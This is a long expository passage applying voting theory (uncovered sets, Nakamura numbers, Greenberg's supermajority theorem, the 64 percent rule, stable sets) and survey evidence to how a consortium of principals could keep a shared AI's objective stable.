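The main reply to the claim that anything can happen is the *uncovered set*, which Nicholas Miller proposed in 1980 and McKelvey extended to spatial voting in 1986. An objective x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains every objective that no other objective covers. In the triangle, (2, 2) covers (5, 5) because all three principals prefer it, so any majority that prefers (5, 5) to a third option also prefers (2, 2) to that option.

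An uncovered objective can beat any other objective directly or in two steps. Suppose B and C replace A's ideal, (0, 0), with (3, 3). A can propose (0, 2), which C prefers to (3, 3), and then (0, 0), which B prefers to (0, 2). A can reverse any other replacement in a similar way, so (0, 0) is uncovered.

Covered objectives are poor choices for people who look ahead, because another option does at least as well against every rival. Miller (2025), in *Covering and the uncovered set*, notes that strategic voting under the amendment procedure, in which the winner of each vote faces the next proposal, always produces an uncovered outcome. McKelvey proved that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the center of the yolk, and Miller's later computations put its edge about 2r to 2.5r from the center in most cases. This is a narrow prediction for a large group with a small yolk, but it rules out much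 less with three principals. In the triangle, it doesn't even rule out A getting everything it wants.

There is fairly good experimental evidence that majority choices cluster even without a core. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran committee experiments in which members earned more money the closer the group's choice was to their assigned ideal point. The choices clustered in the series without a core, and Bianco and colleagues later found that 12 of its 15 outcomes were inside the uncovered set and another was very close.

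They also ran 103 sessions of their own, in groups of 5 and 35. Overall, 65 outcomes fell inside the uncovered set and another 13 just outside. The results varied with the design:

| Group and arrangement of ideal points | Sessions | Inside the uncovered set | Inside or just outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, first arrangement | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 members, second arrangement | 28 | 17 | 21 |
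| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 10 | 13 |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence because the uncovered set made up about 64 percent of the *Pareto set*, the objectives that no alternative improves on for everyone. In the second row, it made up only 18 percent and still contained most of the outcomes, which is stronger evidence.

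Outside the laboratory, Bianco and colleagues traced the US Senate's amendments to an education bill in 1974. The Democratic leadership's version began well outside the estimated uncovered set, and successive amendments moved it inside. But that set overlapped substantially with the outcomes that would be stable under the Senate's 60 percent rule for ending debate, so it isn't clear from this case which of the two explains where the bill ended up.

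Fairness may explain much of the uncovered set's success at predicting decisions in experiments, because the set usually lies in the middle of the ideal points, where payoffs are also roughly equal. *Prosociality in Majority Decisions* (Sauermann 2021) separated the two by moving the equal outcomes while keeping the uncovered set in place. Five-member committees made 94 percent of their decisions inside the uncovered set when it contained the equal outcomes, but only 4 percent when it didn't. The members seem to have cared more about an even result than about strategy. Delegates who answer to a government or to shareholders might not feel free to do the same.

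## How large must a supermajority be for a stable objective?

Even if no principal has a veto, a supermajority rule can keep a shared AI's objective stable, but not the division of its benefits. If the principals disagree about only one matter, any majority is enough to guarantee a stable objective, whatever their opinions. With two matters, the guarantee requires more than two thirds of the votes, with three more than three quarters, and so on toward unanimity. Lower quotas can work for some patterns of opinion, and under certain conditions 64 percent is enough for any number of disagreements.

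### The Nakamura number

Suppose one coalition replaces objective x with y, another replaces y with z, and another replaces z with x. Nobody can belong to all three coalitions, because that principal would have to prefer y to x, z to y and x to z. So if every three winning coalitions share a member, a cycle of three votes is impossible.

The *Nakamura number* of a voting rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura used it in 1979 to work out when a vote can always settle on an option. If there is a veto player, every winning coalition includes that player, and the Nakamura number is infinite by convention.

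Under the 2-of-3 rule, any two pairs of principals overlap, but the three pairs together have no common member, so the Nakamura number is 3. For a 3-of-5 rule, *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) uses the coalitions {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The first two share only principal 3, and the third excludes principal 3, so the number is again 3. Under a 4-of-5 rule, each winning coalition excludes at most one principal, so it takes five coalitions to exclude everyone, and the number is 5.

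The same counting gives a formula for equal votes. With n principals and a quota of q, each winning coalition leaves out at most n − q principals. Coalitions have no common member only if every principal is missing from at least one of them, which takes at least n/(n − q) coalitions. The Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up. With nine principals and a quota of seven, each coalition leaves out at most two. Four coalitions can leave out at most eight of the nine principals, so the Nakamura number is 5.

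For unequal votes, Freixas and Kurz prove that the Nakamura number is at least the total number of votes divided by the total minus the quota, rounded up. It can be higher. In one of their examples, the quota is 90 out of 100 votes, ten members hold nine votes each, four hold two and two hold one. The formula gives 10, but the Nakamura number is 11. A winning coalition can leave out at most ten votes, so it takes ten coalitions to leave out all ten large members. Each of those can leave out only one more vote, so it takes an eleventh to leave out the members with two votes. A consortium that weights votes by contribution is therefore at least as stable, by this measure, as one with equal votes and the same percentage quota.

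If a rule has no veto player, its Nakamura number can exceed 3 only if some losing coalition can block a change. Suppose no losing coalition can block, so that whenever a coalition loses, the players outside it win. Take a minimal winning coalition S and one of its members, i. Without i, the rest of S loses, so i and the players outside S win together. Everyone except i also wins, because i has no veto. These two coalitions and S have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is at most 3. A rule without a veto player can therefore protect an objective from cycles among three alternatives only by letting some minority stop a change.

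### Choosing from a short list

Some decisions about a shared AI involve only a few options, such as which of three finished models to deploy. Kumabe and Mihara (2011), in *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity*, state Nakamura's theorem for this case. The core is guaranteed to contain at least one option, whatever the voters prefer, if and only if the number of options is smaller than the Nakamura number. The original theorem assumes that no voter has cyclic preferences.

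Suppose nine principals with equal votes choose among four models, and replacing a model takes a quota of seven votes. At least one model must be the first choice of three or more principals, because if each model were the first choice of at most two, that would account for only eight of the nine. At most six principals would prefer another model, which is too few to replace it.

With a quota of six, even three models can be too many:

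| Principals | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | X | Y | Z |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Y | Z | X |
| 7, 8 and 9 | Z | X | Y |

Suppose that, among nine principals, six prefer X to Y, six prefer Y to Z, and six prefer Z to X. A charter that requires "at least two thirds" of the votes allows this cycle, while one that requires "more than two thirds" prevents it. Greenberg's *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives* (1979) gives the general condition that, with T options, the quota must exceed (T − 1)/T of the votes.

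Kumabe and Mihara show that the assumption about circular preferences isn't necessary if each voter has at least one option that it likes no less than any other. This matters when the principals are governments or companies, because a delegation that settles its position by an internal vote can have circular preferences. They also show that the same number of options guarantees something stronger than the core, an option that is good enough for at least one member of every winning coalition. In the example with four models, the one with three first choices meets this condition.

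### Greenberg's theorem

An AI's objective can usually vary by degrees, so there are infinitely many options, and the condition for short lists doesn't help under any rule without a veto. Greenberg's main theorem avoids this problem by restricting preferences. A principal has *convex* preferences if, whenever it finds two objectives at least as good as a third, it also finds every compromise between those two at least as good as the third. A principal that prefers whichever objective is nearest its own, as in the triangle of A, B and C, has convex preferences.

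Suppose the possible objectives form a bounded d-dimensional region that has no holes or dents and includes its boundary. Greenberg proves that a stable objective exists for every combination of convex, continuous preferences exactly when the quota exceeds d/(d + 1) of the votes. At or below that threshold, some combinations still have a stable objective, but others don't.

Keiding and Peleg (2001), in *Stable voting procedures for committees in economic environments*, state the result for any simple game, including those with unequal votes. If there is a veto player, a stable objective always exists, because the AI can't be moved away from the veto player's favorite objective without that player's consent. If there is no veto player, a stable objective is guaranteed exactly when d is at most the Nakamura number minus 2.

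For nine principals with one vote each, the two theorems give these limits:

| Votes needed, out of 9 | Nakamura number | Longest list with a sure stable option | Most dimensions with a sure stable objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | Infinite | Any | Any |

In a consortium of nine, a quota of six guarantees no more stability than a quota of five, because six is exactly two thirds of nine and the theorem requires more than two thirds for two dimensions. A quota of seven exceeds three quarters, which is enough for three dimensions. If the consortium wants a supermajority for stability, it should therefore require seven votes rather than six.

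The number d + 1 comes from geometry, and the argument is short if every principal prefers objectives closer to their own ideal point. A coalition can agree on a change if and only if the current objective lies outside the region that its members' ideal points span, such as the line segment between two points or the triangle between three. An objective is therefore stable if and only if it lies in the region of every winning coalition. Eduard Helly proved that in d dimensions, a finite collection of such regions has a common point if every d + 1 of them do.

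With nine principals, a quota of seven and three dimensions, any four winning coalitions together leave out at most eight principals. At least one principal therefore belongs to all four, and its ideal point lies in all four regions. By Helly's theorem, all the regions have a common point, and an AI with that objective is safe from every winning coalition.

The fewer the principals, the closer the required quota is to unanimity:

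| Principals | Quota for one dimension | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 100 | 51 | 67 | 76 | 81 |

If no principal has a veto, the Nakamura number is at most the number of principals, so n principals are guaranteed a stable objective in at most n − 2 dimensions. When principals disagree along two dimensions, such as caution and concern for outsiders, a group of three needs unanimity to guarantee a stable objective, while a group of 100 needs only 67 votes.

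A stable objective may exist without any voting procedure that reliably leads to it. Keiding and Peleg look for procedures that give winning coalitions exactly the power the charter promises them and that always have an outcome where no group of voters can gain by changing their votes together. Such a procedure exists if there is a veto player. Without one, it exists under Greenberg's condition if the set of possible objectives is unbounded and no principal likes objectives extremely far from its ideal. But they prove that if the possible objectives form, for example, a disk or a ball, no such procedure exists without a veto player, however high the quota. The procedure must work for every combination of convex preferences, so their result rules out a guarantee of stability but does not imply that votes will fail in practice.

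### The arrangement that needs the highest quota

Greenberg showed that his threshold can't be any lower by constructing a case where a slightly lower one leaves no stable objective. Crès and Ünver go through the construction, which extends the argument about the triangle of A, B and C to any number of dimensions. It uses a *simplex*, the simplest solid shape in a given number of dimensions, such as a triangle in two or a triangular pyramid in three. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners. One voter's ideal point is at each corner, and each voter prefers objectives closer to their ideal point.

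1. If the AI's objective is outside the simplex, every voter prefers the nearest point of the simplex.
2. If it is inside, pick a face that doesn't contain it. The ideal points of all the voters but one are on that face, and all of these voters prefer the nearest point of the face.

If d + 1 voters sit at the corners of a d-dimensional simplex, at least d of them can agree on a change, whatever the objective. In a tetrahedron, three of the four voters can always agree on a change, so the quota for three dimensions must exceed three quarters.

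The same thing happens in larger groups if equal blocs replace single voters. Suppose nine principals form three blocs of three, with ideal points at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6), the corners of the triangle from the last section. Any two blocs have six votes, so with a quota of six, every objective loses to another.

Raising the quota to seven makes every objective in the triangle stable. A winning coalition now needs at least one member of each bloc, and no move from a point in the triangle brings the AI closer to all three corners. Crès and Ünver point out that the same happens with single voters at the corners of a simplex, where the lowest quota that makes at least one point stable makes every point stable.

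This arrangement, which specialists often call a worst case, is probably rare in a large electorate, since the voters would have to gather in equal numbers at a few extreme points, but it is normal in a small consortium. When three principals disagree in two dimensions, their ideal points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. When four principals disagree in three dimensions, their ideal points almost always form a tetrahedron.

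### Why this agrees with the veto theorem

The division of a benefit is also an objective, with one dimension fewer than the number of principals. If nine principals divide one unit, any eight shares determine the ninth, so the division has eight dimensions. A quota of eight votes guarantees a stable objective in at most seven dimensions. With n principals, the quota must exceed (n − 1)/n of the n votes, or n − 1 votes, so only unanimity guarantees a stable division.

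The division game also has the worst arrangement. Each principal's ideal is to have everything, and these n ideals are the corners of a simplex in n − 1 dimensions. The principals judge a division by their own share instead of by its distance from their ideal, but the effect is the same. Whatever the division, some group of n − 1 principals can still take the remaining principal's share.

A supermajority rule gives an AI consortium limited protection when a single vote can change both the objective and the division of benefits. Suppose a charter requires seven votes out of nine for such a change. Any seven principals can then keep the objective and take the shares of the other two, so no combination of objective and division is stable, even if everyone agrees about the objective. A quota of seven protects the objective only if the charter settles the division separately and the seven can't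 rewrite that part. Even then, an objective that specifies whose work the AI does first is partly a division of benefits, which adds dimensions to the decision.

### The 64 percent rule

Greenberg's theorem covers every arrangement of opinions, including three hostile blocs of equal size. In *On 64%-Majority Rule*, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff (1988) consider voters whose opinions are more alike. They show that a 64 percent majority rule eliminates all voting cycles, in any number of dimensions, if the voters have enough of what the paper calls social consensus.

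The consensus has two parts. First, voters' preferences must be such that, roughly, a straight line, or a flat surface in three dimensions, can separate the voters who prefer one objective to another from everyone else. Voters who prefer the objective nearest their ideal point satisfy this condition, because the dividing line runs halfway between the two objectives. Second, the voters' ideal points must fill a region without holes or dents, either evenly or thinning out gradually from a single center. Separate camps with empty space between them violate this second condition.

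In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) show that no alternative objective can gain a 64 percent majority against the ideal of the *mean voter*, which is the average of all the ideal points. Their theorem is a multidimensional counterpart to the median voter theorem, but it requires a higher quota and stronger assumptions.

Suppose a very large number of voters have ideal points spread evenly over the triangle, and the AI's objective is at the triangle's center of gravity. The supporters of any change all lie on one side of a line, and the center of gravity lies on the other. The supporters' side can contain at most 5/9 of the triangle's area. It comes closest to that limit when the line runs parallel to one edge and almost through the center of gravity, because the line then cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two thirds as long and 4/9 of the area. A quota above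 5/9, or about 55.6 percent, is therefore enough to keep the objective in place. If all the voters were at the corners instead, two thirds of them would support a change.

For an even spread over a region of d dimensions, the largest possible share of supporters is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. It is 1/2 in one dimension, 5/9 in two and 37/64 in three, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, as d grows. Uneven spreads that satisfy the conditions can need a somewhat higher quota in the same number of dimensions, but it is always below 64 percent.

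| Dimensions | Quota must exceed, for any arrangement | Quota must exceed, for an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 61.4% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | 63.2% |

For a shared AI with many disputed issues, the difference between these columns is the difference between near-unanimity and a fairly ordinary supermajority.

### Can a handful of states or firms rely on 64 percent?

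Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a few principals, because it assumes a continuous spread of opinion and their views are only a few separate points. It could still be a good approximation, depending on how many principals there are and where they stand.

With three principals, a 64 percent rule requires two votes, and the 2-of-3 rule has no stable objective in two dimensions unless the principals' ideal points lie on one line. With five principals, it requires four votes. A quota of four out of five always gives a stable objective in up to three dimensions, but this follows from Greenberg's theorem, which doesn't require consensus among the principals.

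With nine principals, a 64 percent threshold means six votes, and whether a stable objective exists depends on how the principals' ideal points are arranged. If the points are evenly spaced around a circle, the center is stable, because the supporters of any move away from it all lie within one half of the circle, and no half contains more than five principals. If the principals form three equal blocs, every objective loses to some alternative, as shown above.

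Geopolitical alliances and commercial rivalries tend to produce blocs, so Caplin and Nalebuff's condition would be more likely to hold among similar democracies, or firms in the same line of business, than in a consortium that includes rival powers. Even among similar principals, nine or fifteen opinions are too few to show whether the condition holds, and a change of government in one member could break it. The theorem would be more useful if thousands of shareholders or millions of citizens voted on the AI's objective.

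Crès and Ünver give another reason to be optimistic about large groups. They start from Greenberg's arrangement, with one voter at each corner of a simplex and as many issues as the arrangement requires. They suppose that proposals differ only along a few ideological lines, which link the issues at random. As the number of issues and voters grows, the voters' positions along these lines become almost symmetrical, and it becomes almost certain that no proposal can beat the mean voter's ideal under simple majority rule. They use this to explain why constitutions and corporate charters that cover dozens of issues rarely set quotas above 70 percent. Their result also depends on large numbers, so it gives little assurance to a group of five states.

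### What a high quota costs

Raising the quota can enlarge the core but never shrink it, because any group that could block a change under a lower quota can still block it. Miller argues that a large core is also a defect, because outcomes then don't respond when opinions change, which can lead to gridlock. He thinks a small core is best, ideally one with a single outcome.

When the five principals disagreed only about caution, with ideal settings of 10, 30, 45, 70 and 90, the only stable setting under simple majority rule was 45. With a quota of four, every setting from 30 to 70 is stable, and with a quota of five, every setting from 10 to 90 is. If the AI is at 45 and an accident leads each principal to raise its ideal setting by 10 points, a simple majority would raise the AI's setting to 55. With a quota of four, the AI would stay at 45 even though all five principals have become more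 cautious, because only three of them prefer 55 to 45.

Under a high quota, the AI's starting point can also decide the outcome. If the five principals need four votes to move the AI, it stays where it starts, whether at 30 or at 70, although in either case three of them would prefer 45.

In two dimensions, the starting point can matter even more. In the example with three blocs of three, suppose the quota is seven and the bloc at (0, 0) trained the AI before the others joined, giving it that bloc's own ideal objective. The other six principals would prefer (3, 3), which is about 4.2 from each of their ideals instead of 6, but they are one vote short. The objective at (0, 0) is therefore as stable as a compromise in the middle of the triangle, and the bloc can keep it by refusing to vote for anything else.

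With a high quota, the most important decision about a shared AI may be the choice of its first objective, which somebody may have to make before the voting rule takes effect. A developer that trains the first version gets to make this choice, even if it later holds no more votes than anyone else. A winning coalition will replace any objective that everyone likes less than some alternative, but a blocking minority can keep one that suits nobody else.

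A charter could weaken the first objective's advantage by making every objective expire after a year unless a winning coalition renews it, but this would shift the advantage to someone else. If the AI stops when no proposal passes, three of the nine principals can shut it down, whereas before they could only keep its objective unchanged. If every principal would accept almost any objective rather than have no AI, whoever has the right to make the final proposal before the deadline can get something close to their own ideal.

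In 1762, Jean-Jacques Rousseau advised that grave questions should require something close to unanimity, and urgent ones a smaller margin. A decision about a powerful AI's objective could be both grave and urgent. If the AI begins to behave dangerously, a quota of eight out of nine lets two principals delay a correction.

For this reason, some theorists look for the lowest quota that still prevents instability. *Political Design Meets Policy Complexity* (Pongou and Tondji, 2020) does this for a legislature that can amend a proposal several times before adopting anything. In Greenberg's setting, a challenger faces the status quo once and takes effect if it wins. Pongou and Tondji find that lower quotas are enough with repeated amendments and fully rational voters. For a choice among three options, a simple majority is enough, whereas the single vote requires two thirds. If no voter is ever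 indifferent between two options, a simple majority is enough for any number of options or dimensions.

These results assume that voters can work out where a series of amendments will end. They also use a different kind of stability from the core. An objective can be safe in the model even when a majority prefers something else, because its members expect later changes to leave them worse off. This would protect an AI only weakly if a majority could make its first change permanent, since its members would have no later changes to fear.

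Setting different quotas for different kinds of change could also reduce this drawback. Pongou and Tondji mention that Nebraska's legislature can raise property taxes in line with inflation by a simple majority but needs three quarters for larger increases. A consortium could similarly require three votes out of five to make its AI more cautious and four to make it less so. For the same five principals, the stable settings would then run from 45 to 70, instead of from 30 to 70 when every change needs four votes. If the AI started at 30, three principals could raise it to 45, but if it started at 70, it would stay there.

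## On how many dimensions do people disagree about AI objectives?

Without a veto player, a stable objective is guaranteed only if the quota exceeds d/(d + 1) of the votes, where d is the number of dimensions on which the principals disagree. Anyone writing a charter therefore needs an estimate of d. Counting the issues probably overestimates d, because opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. Good evidence for this comes from legislatures, where people bargain over real decisions, though not over AI. Surveys about AI cover the right subject, but they poll the public rather than states or companies with a share of control.

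### Two dimensions in the US Congress

Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analyzed nearly every recorded vote in the US Congress from 1789 to 1985, about 10.4 million individual decisions. Their model gives each legislator a position in a space, and each vote two positions, one for the outcome if the measure passes and one if it fails. In the model, legislators usually vote for the closer outcome, and are most likely to do otherwise when the two are almost equally close. A computer searches for the positions that best fit the votes, without using party membership.

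One dimension accounts for about 80 percent of the decisions. A second raises this to 83.5 percent, and a third would have added only one more percentage point in the Senate. These figures look better than they are, because guessing that every legislator votes with the majority would already be right about two thirds of the time. Two dimensions remove about half of the errors in that guess. Voteview, a website of congressional voting data, reports a later analysis in which two dimensions fit 88 percent of 15.7 million choices.

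After the Second World War, the first dimension mostly separated left from right on economic questions such as the minimum wage, and the second mostly separated North from South on civil rights.

Kenneth Koford objected that one dimension can fit many votes even when there are really several, since most votes line up with it at least partly. Poole and Rosenthal replied with a calculation. If legislators were spread evenly over two equally important dimensions, and voted with the error rate that the two-dimensional model found, one dimension would fit only 69.4 percent of decisions instead of 80. They also tried adding up to 50 dimensions for three Houses of Representatives:

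| House | Fit with one dimension | Effect of more dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1851–52 | 70.2% | Up to four help, but four still fit only 78% |
| 1957–58 | 78.0% | A second clearly helps, with little gain after that |
| 1981–82 | 84.1% | A second helps slightly, and the rest add almost nothing |

Koford still held, in a published exchange (Poole, Rosenthal and Koford 1991), that "much roll call voting in Congress does not fit a single dimension".

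The House of 1851–52 may be the most instructive case for a consortium. The model fits badly in that House, when its party system was collapsing over slavery, and also between 1815 and 1825, after the Federalist Party collapsed. In calmer periods, the main dimension runs from strong loyalty to one party to strong loyalty to the other, so parties are probably a large part of why votes fall on one line. States or companies sharing an AI would have no parties, so unless alliances played the same role, their disagreements might not fall along one line so neatly.

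### What bundling does to the quota

If issues do come in packages, a lower quota may be enough. Crès and Ünver illustrate this with two items in a government budget, military helicopters and kindergarten places. Spending on each could vary separately, which makes two dimensions. But if a candidate's position between left and right determines both, every platform on offer lies on one line. A voter whose ideal is off the line votes for the nearest platform, just as if that ideal were the nearest point on the line.

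If the links between issues are random, a quota near 50 percent is enough for a very large group, even in Greenberg's worst case. Crès and Ünver treat the links as random because news events keep changing them. For instance, a terrorist attack might make candidates of every ideology want more helicopters.

For small groups in the same worst case, their formulas give ceilings on the share of voters that some rival proposal could win against the mean position, averaged over the random links:

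| Voters | Every issue separate | Two ideological lines | One ideological line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 89% | At most 78% | At most 64% |
| 15 | 93% | At most 72% | At most 60% |

These are averages, so an unlucky set of links could leave a group of nine worse off than the table shows. Crès and Ünver also acknowledge that their result relies on strong assumptions. The links must be random, and the voters' ideal points must all be equally far from one another.

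For a shared AI, the most doubtful assumption is that proposals stay on the lines. Election candidates bundle issues partly because voters have little time and partly because an ideology makes their promises more credible. A few delegations with technical staff could instead amend an AI's objective one clause at a time. Once a principal can propose any mixture, bundling no longer limits the agenda. Two lines may also be too few. Crès and Ünver mention the 2005 French debate over the European constitution, in which people divided differently over left versus right, national sovereignty, and religion.

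### What people want from chatbots

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology. A sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. Polis, an online tool for group discussion, then mapped the participants by how they voted and sorted them into two groups.

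The groups agreed about most statements. For each statement, Huang and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that a member of each group agreed with it. The median product was 0.70, which is what 84 percent support in both groups would give. The lowest was 0.04, so a few statements divided the groups sharply.

The map has two dimensions because Polis's standard method draws it that way, so the experiment doesn't show that opinion about chatbots is two-dimensional. Voting on one rule at a time can also hide disagreement. Nearly everyone might want an AI to be honest and kind but disagree about what it should do when it can't be both. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

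Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, asked 1,649 American adults about these conflicts directly. In each of ten scenarios, participants chose between two responses, each favoring a different value. The scenarios covered every pair of the five values tested. In one, a user with little in savings wants to resign after a bad day at work. The AI can discuss the consequences first, which counts as helpfulness, or just write the resignation letter, which counts as respect for autonomy. Safety came first for 32.6 percent of participants, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6.

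Each participant's answers give five weights that add up to 1, so participants can differ in four dimensions. The direction that explains the most variation among them accounts for only 35 percent of it, compared with 25 percent if the variation were spread evenly over all four dimensions. The second direction can't explain more than the first, so the two together explain at most 70 percent. This looks much less orderly than voting in Congress, although the percentages measure different things. Political identity closely matches votes in Congress but had almost no connection with the participants' values.

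Some of this disorder may come from the method. Each person's weights depend on about ten choices, so chance adds variation in every direction. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines another problem, which is that people who don't care either way must still pick something, and their answers can look like a lasting difference in values. Mitic and colleagues showed every scenario twice, with the options reversed, and counted only consistent choices. On average, participants were consistent in 79 percent of the scenarios. They took nine seconds longer on the others, which suggests they were nearly indifferent.

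### Studies that choose the dimensions

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which covers 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each. The researchers wrote most of the answers to differ along two scales from earlier research on world values, one from traditional to secular and the other from security to self-expression. They chose these scales in advance, so the survey can't measure how many dimensions matter.

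It does show that, in every country, scores on the two scales form a single peak near the middle, with substantial numbers of people in all four corners. This resembles the social consensus behind the 64 percent rule, so a 64 percent quota might be adequate for a very large electorate voting on these matters. The wide spread within each country also means that nationality alone doesn't determine what a delegation would want.

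In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how important various qualities are in an AI. The answers form two clusters. People largely agree about qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency, which have average ratings between 86 and 89. They disagree much more about the other cluster, which includes creativity and values. Value alignment has an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

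The participants then talked to 21 models and scored the responses. Length, formatting, refusals and similar features explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores. The other 94 percent came from the topic, the person, the content of the response and chance.

*PRISM-X* (2026) used an AI model to extract contrasts, such as warm against impersonal, from the instructions that people wrote for a chatbot in 2023 and 2025. It sorted these contrasts into six clusters, but the sorting method requires the number of clusters to be chosen in advance. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that 1,095 participants disagreed about 85.3 percent of the responses they rated. Any difference between raters on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, and each response usually had about three raters. Three people answering at random would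 differ 96 percent of the time, so the 85.3 percent figure is little evidence of how deeply people disagree.

All of these studies measured opinions about chatbots. Governments or companies bargaining over a powerful AI would also care about whose army may use it, who may inspect it and who gets computing time in a shortage. Disagreements about these matters could add dimensions that a survey of chatbot users would miss. Some of these disagreements are about how to divide benefits, and no quota short of unanimity can make such a division stable.

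### Has anyone measured a majority cycle?

No one seems to have directly measured a majority cycle in what people want from AI yet. The survey by Mitic and colleagues is nearly suited to detecting one, because it compares every pair of values. But each pair appears in only one scenario, and the details of the scenario affect people's choices. When little was at stake, 54 percent of the choices favored autonomy, compared with 46 percent when much was at stake. Even if majorities preferred safety to honesty, honesty to autonomy and autonomy to safety, the differences between scenarios could explain the cycle.

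Kirk and colleagues found that no model was the majority's favorite. In their US sample, the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being chosen from a set of four. This doesn't imply a cycle, because a model with that share can still beat each of the others head to head.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated performance measures, such as accuracy and speed, rather than people as voters who rank AI models, and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test. It searched every set of three measures, so it had many chances to find a cycle in each subject. Still, where three measures form a cycle, three principals who each cared about a different one of them would face the same cycle when choosing a model.

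*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when at least three people rank AI responses and every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real opinions are not random in this way, and one response may still beat all the others even if the others form a cycle.

### The quotas these numbers imply

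The evidence gives several candidates for d, and Greenberg's theorem turns each of them into a quota:

| Dimensions | Source of the number | Quota must exceed | 5 principals | 9 principals | 15 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main dimension in Congress | 50% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | Both dimensions in Congress | 66.7% | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| 4 | Five values in Mitic and colleagues | 80% | 5 | 8 | 13 |
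| 6 | Clusters in *PRISM-X* | 85.7% | 5 | 8 | 13 |

For groups of these sizes, the required quota is the same whether the true number of dimensions is four or six. It depends more on whether the principals' disagreements on different issues go together, as they usually have in Congress, or vary separately, as they seem to among chatbot users. Nine principals need seven votes if their disagreements go together and eight if they vary separately, while five principals need four votes in the first case and unanimity in the second. The case for the lower quotas depends on evidence from a legislature with strong parties, so a small consortium should probably not count on them.

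Greenberg's theorem doesn't account for how important each dimension is, so even a trivial second disagreement raises the quota that guarantees a stable objective from one half to two thirds. But a trivial disagreement may let a majority move the AI only slightly. Suppose any two of three principals can change the AI's objective, and the three want caution levels of 0, 5 and 10. The middle principal also wants a weight of 1 for outsiders, while the other two want 0. No objective is stable, because the three ideal points form a triangle, but the triangle is so flat that its yolk has a radius of only about 0.5. A single vote can therefore move the AI at most about 1 unit farther from the yolk's center. If the middle principal wanted a weight of 5, a single vote could move it up to about 4 units farther.

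## Which outcomes are predicted when the core is empty?

When any two of three principals can take an AI's whole benefit, some pair can object to any given division because the two could get more by themselves. The core is therefore empty and gives no prediction. Other theories make predictions by disregarding some of these objections. They differ in which ones they disregard, so their predictions for A, B and C range from an equal split to two thirds for one principal and nothing for another.

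### Stable sets

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution of 1944 applies to a whole set of divisions at once. One division *dominates* another if every member of some coalition gets more under it and that coalition can secure those shares by itself. In the 2-of-3 game, a division dominates another whenever two principals get more under it. A *stable set* meets two conditions, which Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020) define in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*:

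1. *Internal stability*: no division in the set dominates another division in the set.
2. *External stability*: for every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

Ray and Vohra (2013) write in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a "standard of behavior". If the principals accept the standard, no coalition can use one accepted division to overturn another. If some of them depart from it, a coalition is able and willing to restore it.

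For A, B and C, the best-known stable set contains the three half-and-half splits, (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). It is internally stable because moving from one of these splits to another raises only one principal's share, and domination requires raising two. It is externally stable because, if a division gives two principals less than a half each, the split that gives both of them a half dominates it. Otherwise at least two principals hold a half or more, so they hold exactly a half each and the division is already in the set.

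Suppose A and B hold half each, and C offers B three quarters. This objection does not count in the theory, because the new division, (0, 3/4, 1/4), is outside the set, and A and C can replace it by taking half each. B would then end up with nothing, so B has a reason to refuse C's offer.

Other stable sets treat the principals unequally. Suppose C always gets 0.2, and A and B divide the other 0.8 in any way they like. These divisions form a *discriminatory* stable set. Two principals never both gain by moving from one of these divisions to another, because C's share stays the same and whatever A gains B loses. From any division outside the set, two principals can both gain by moving to one inside it. If C has more than 0.2, A and B have less than 0.8 between them, and both can gain by cutting C's share to 0.2. If C has less than 0.2, either A or B has at most a half, and that principal and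 C both gain from a split of 0.8 and 0.2. The argument works for any fixed share below a half. It fails at exactly a half, because A and B could then take a half each, and C could not offer either of them more.

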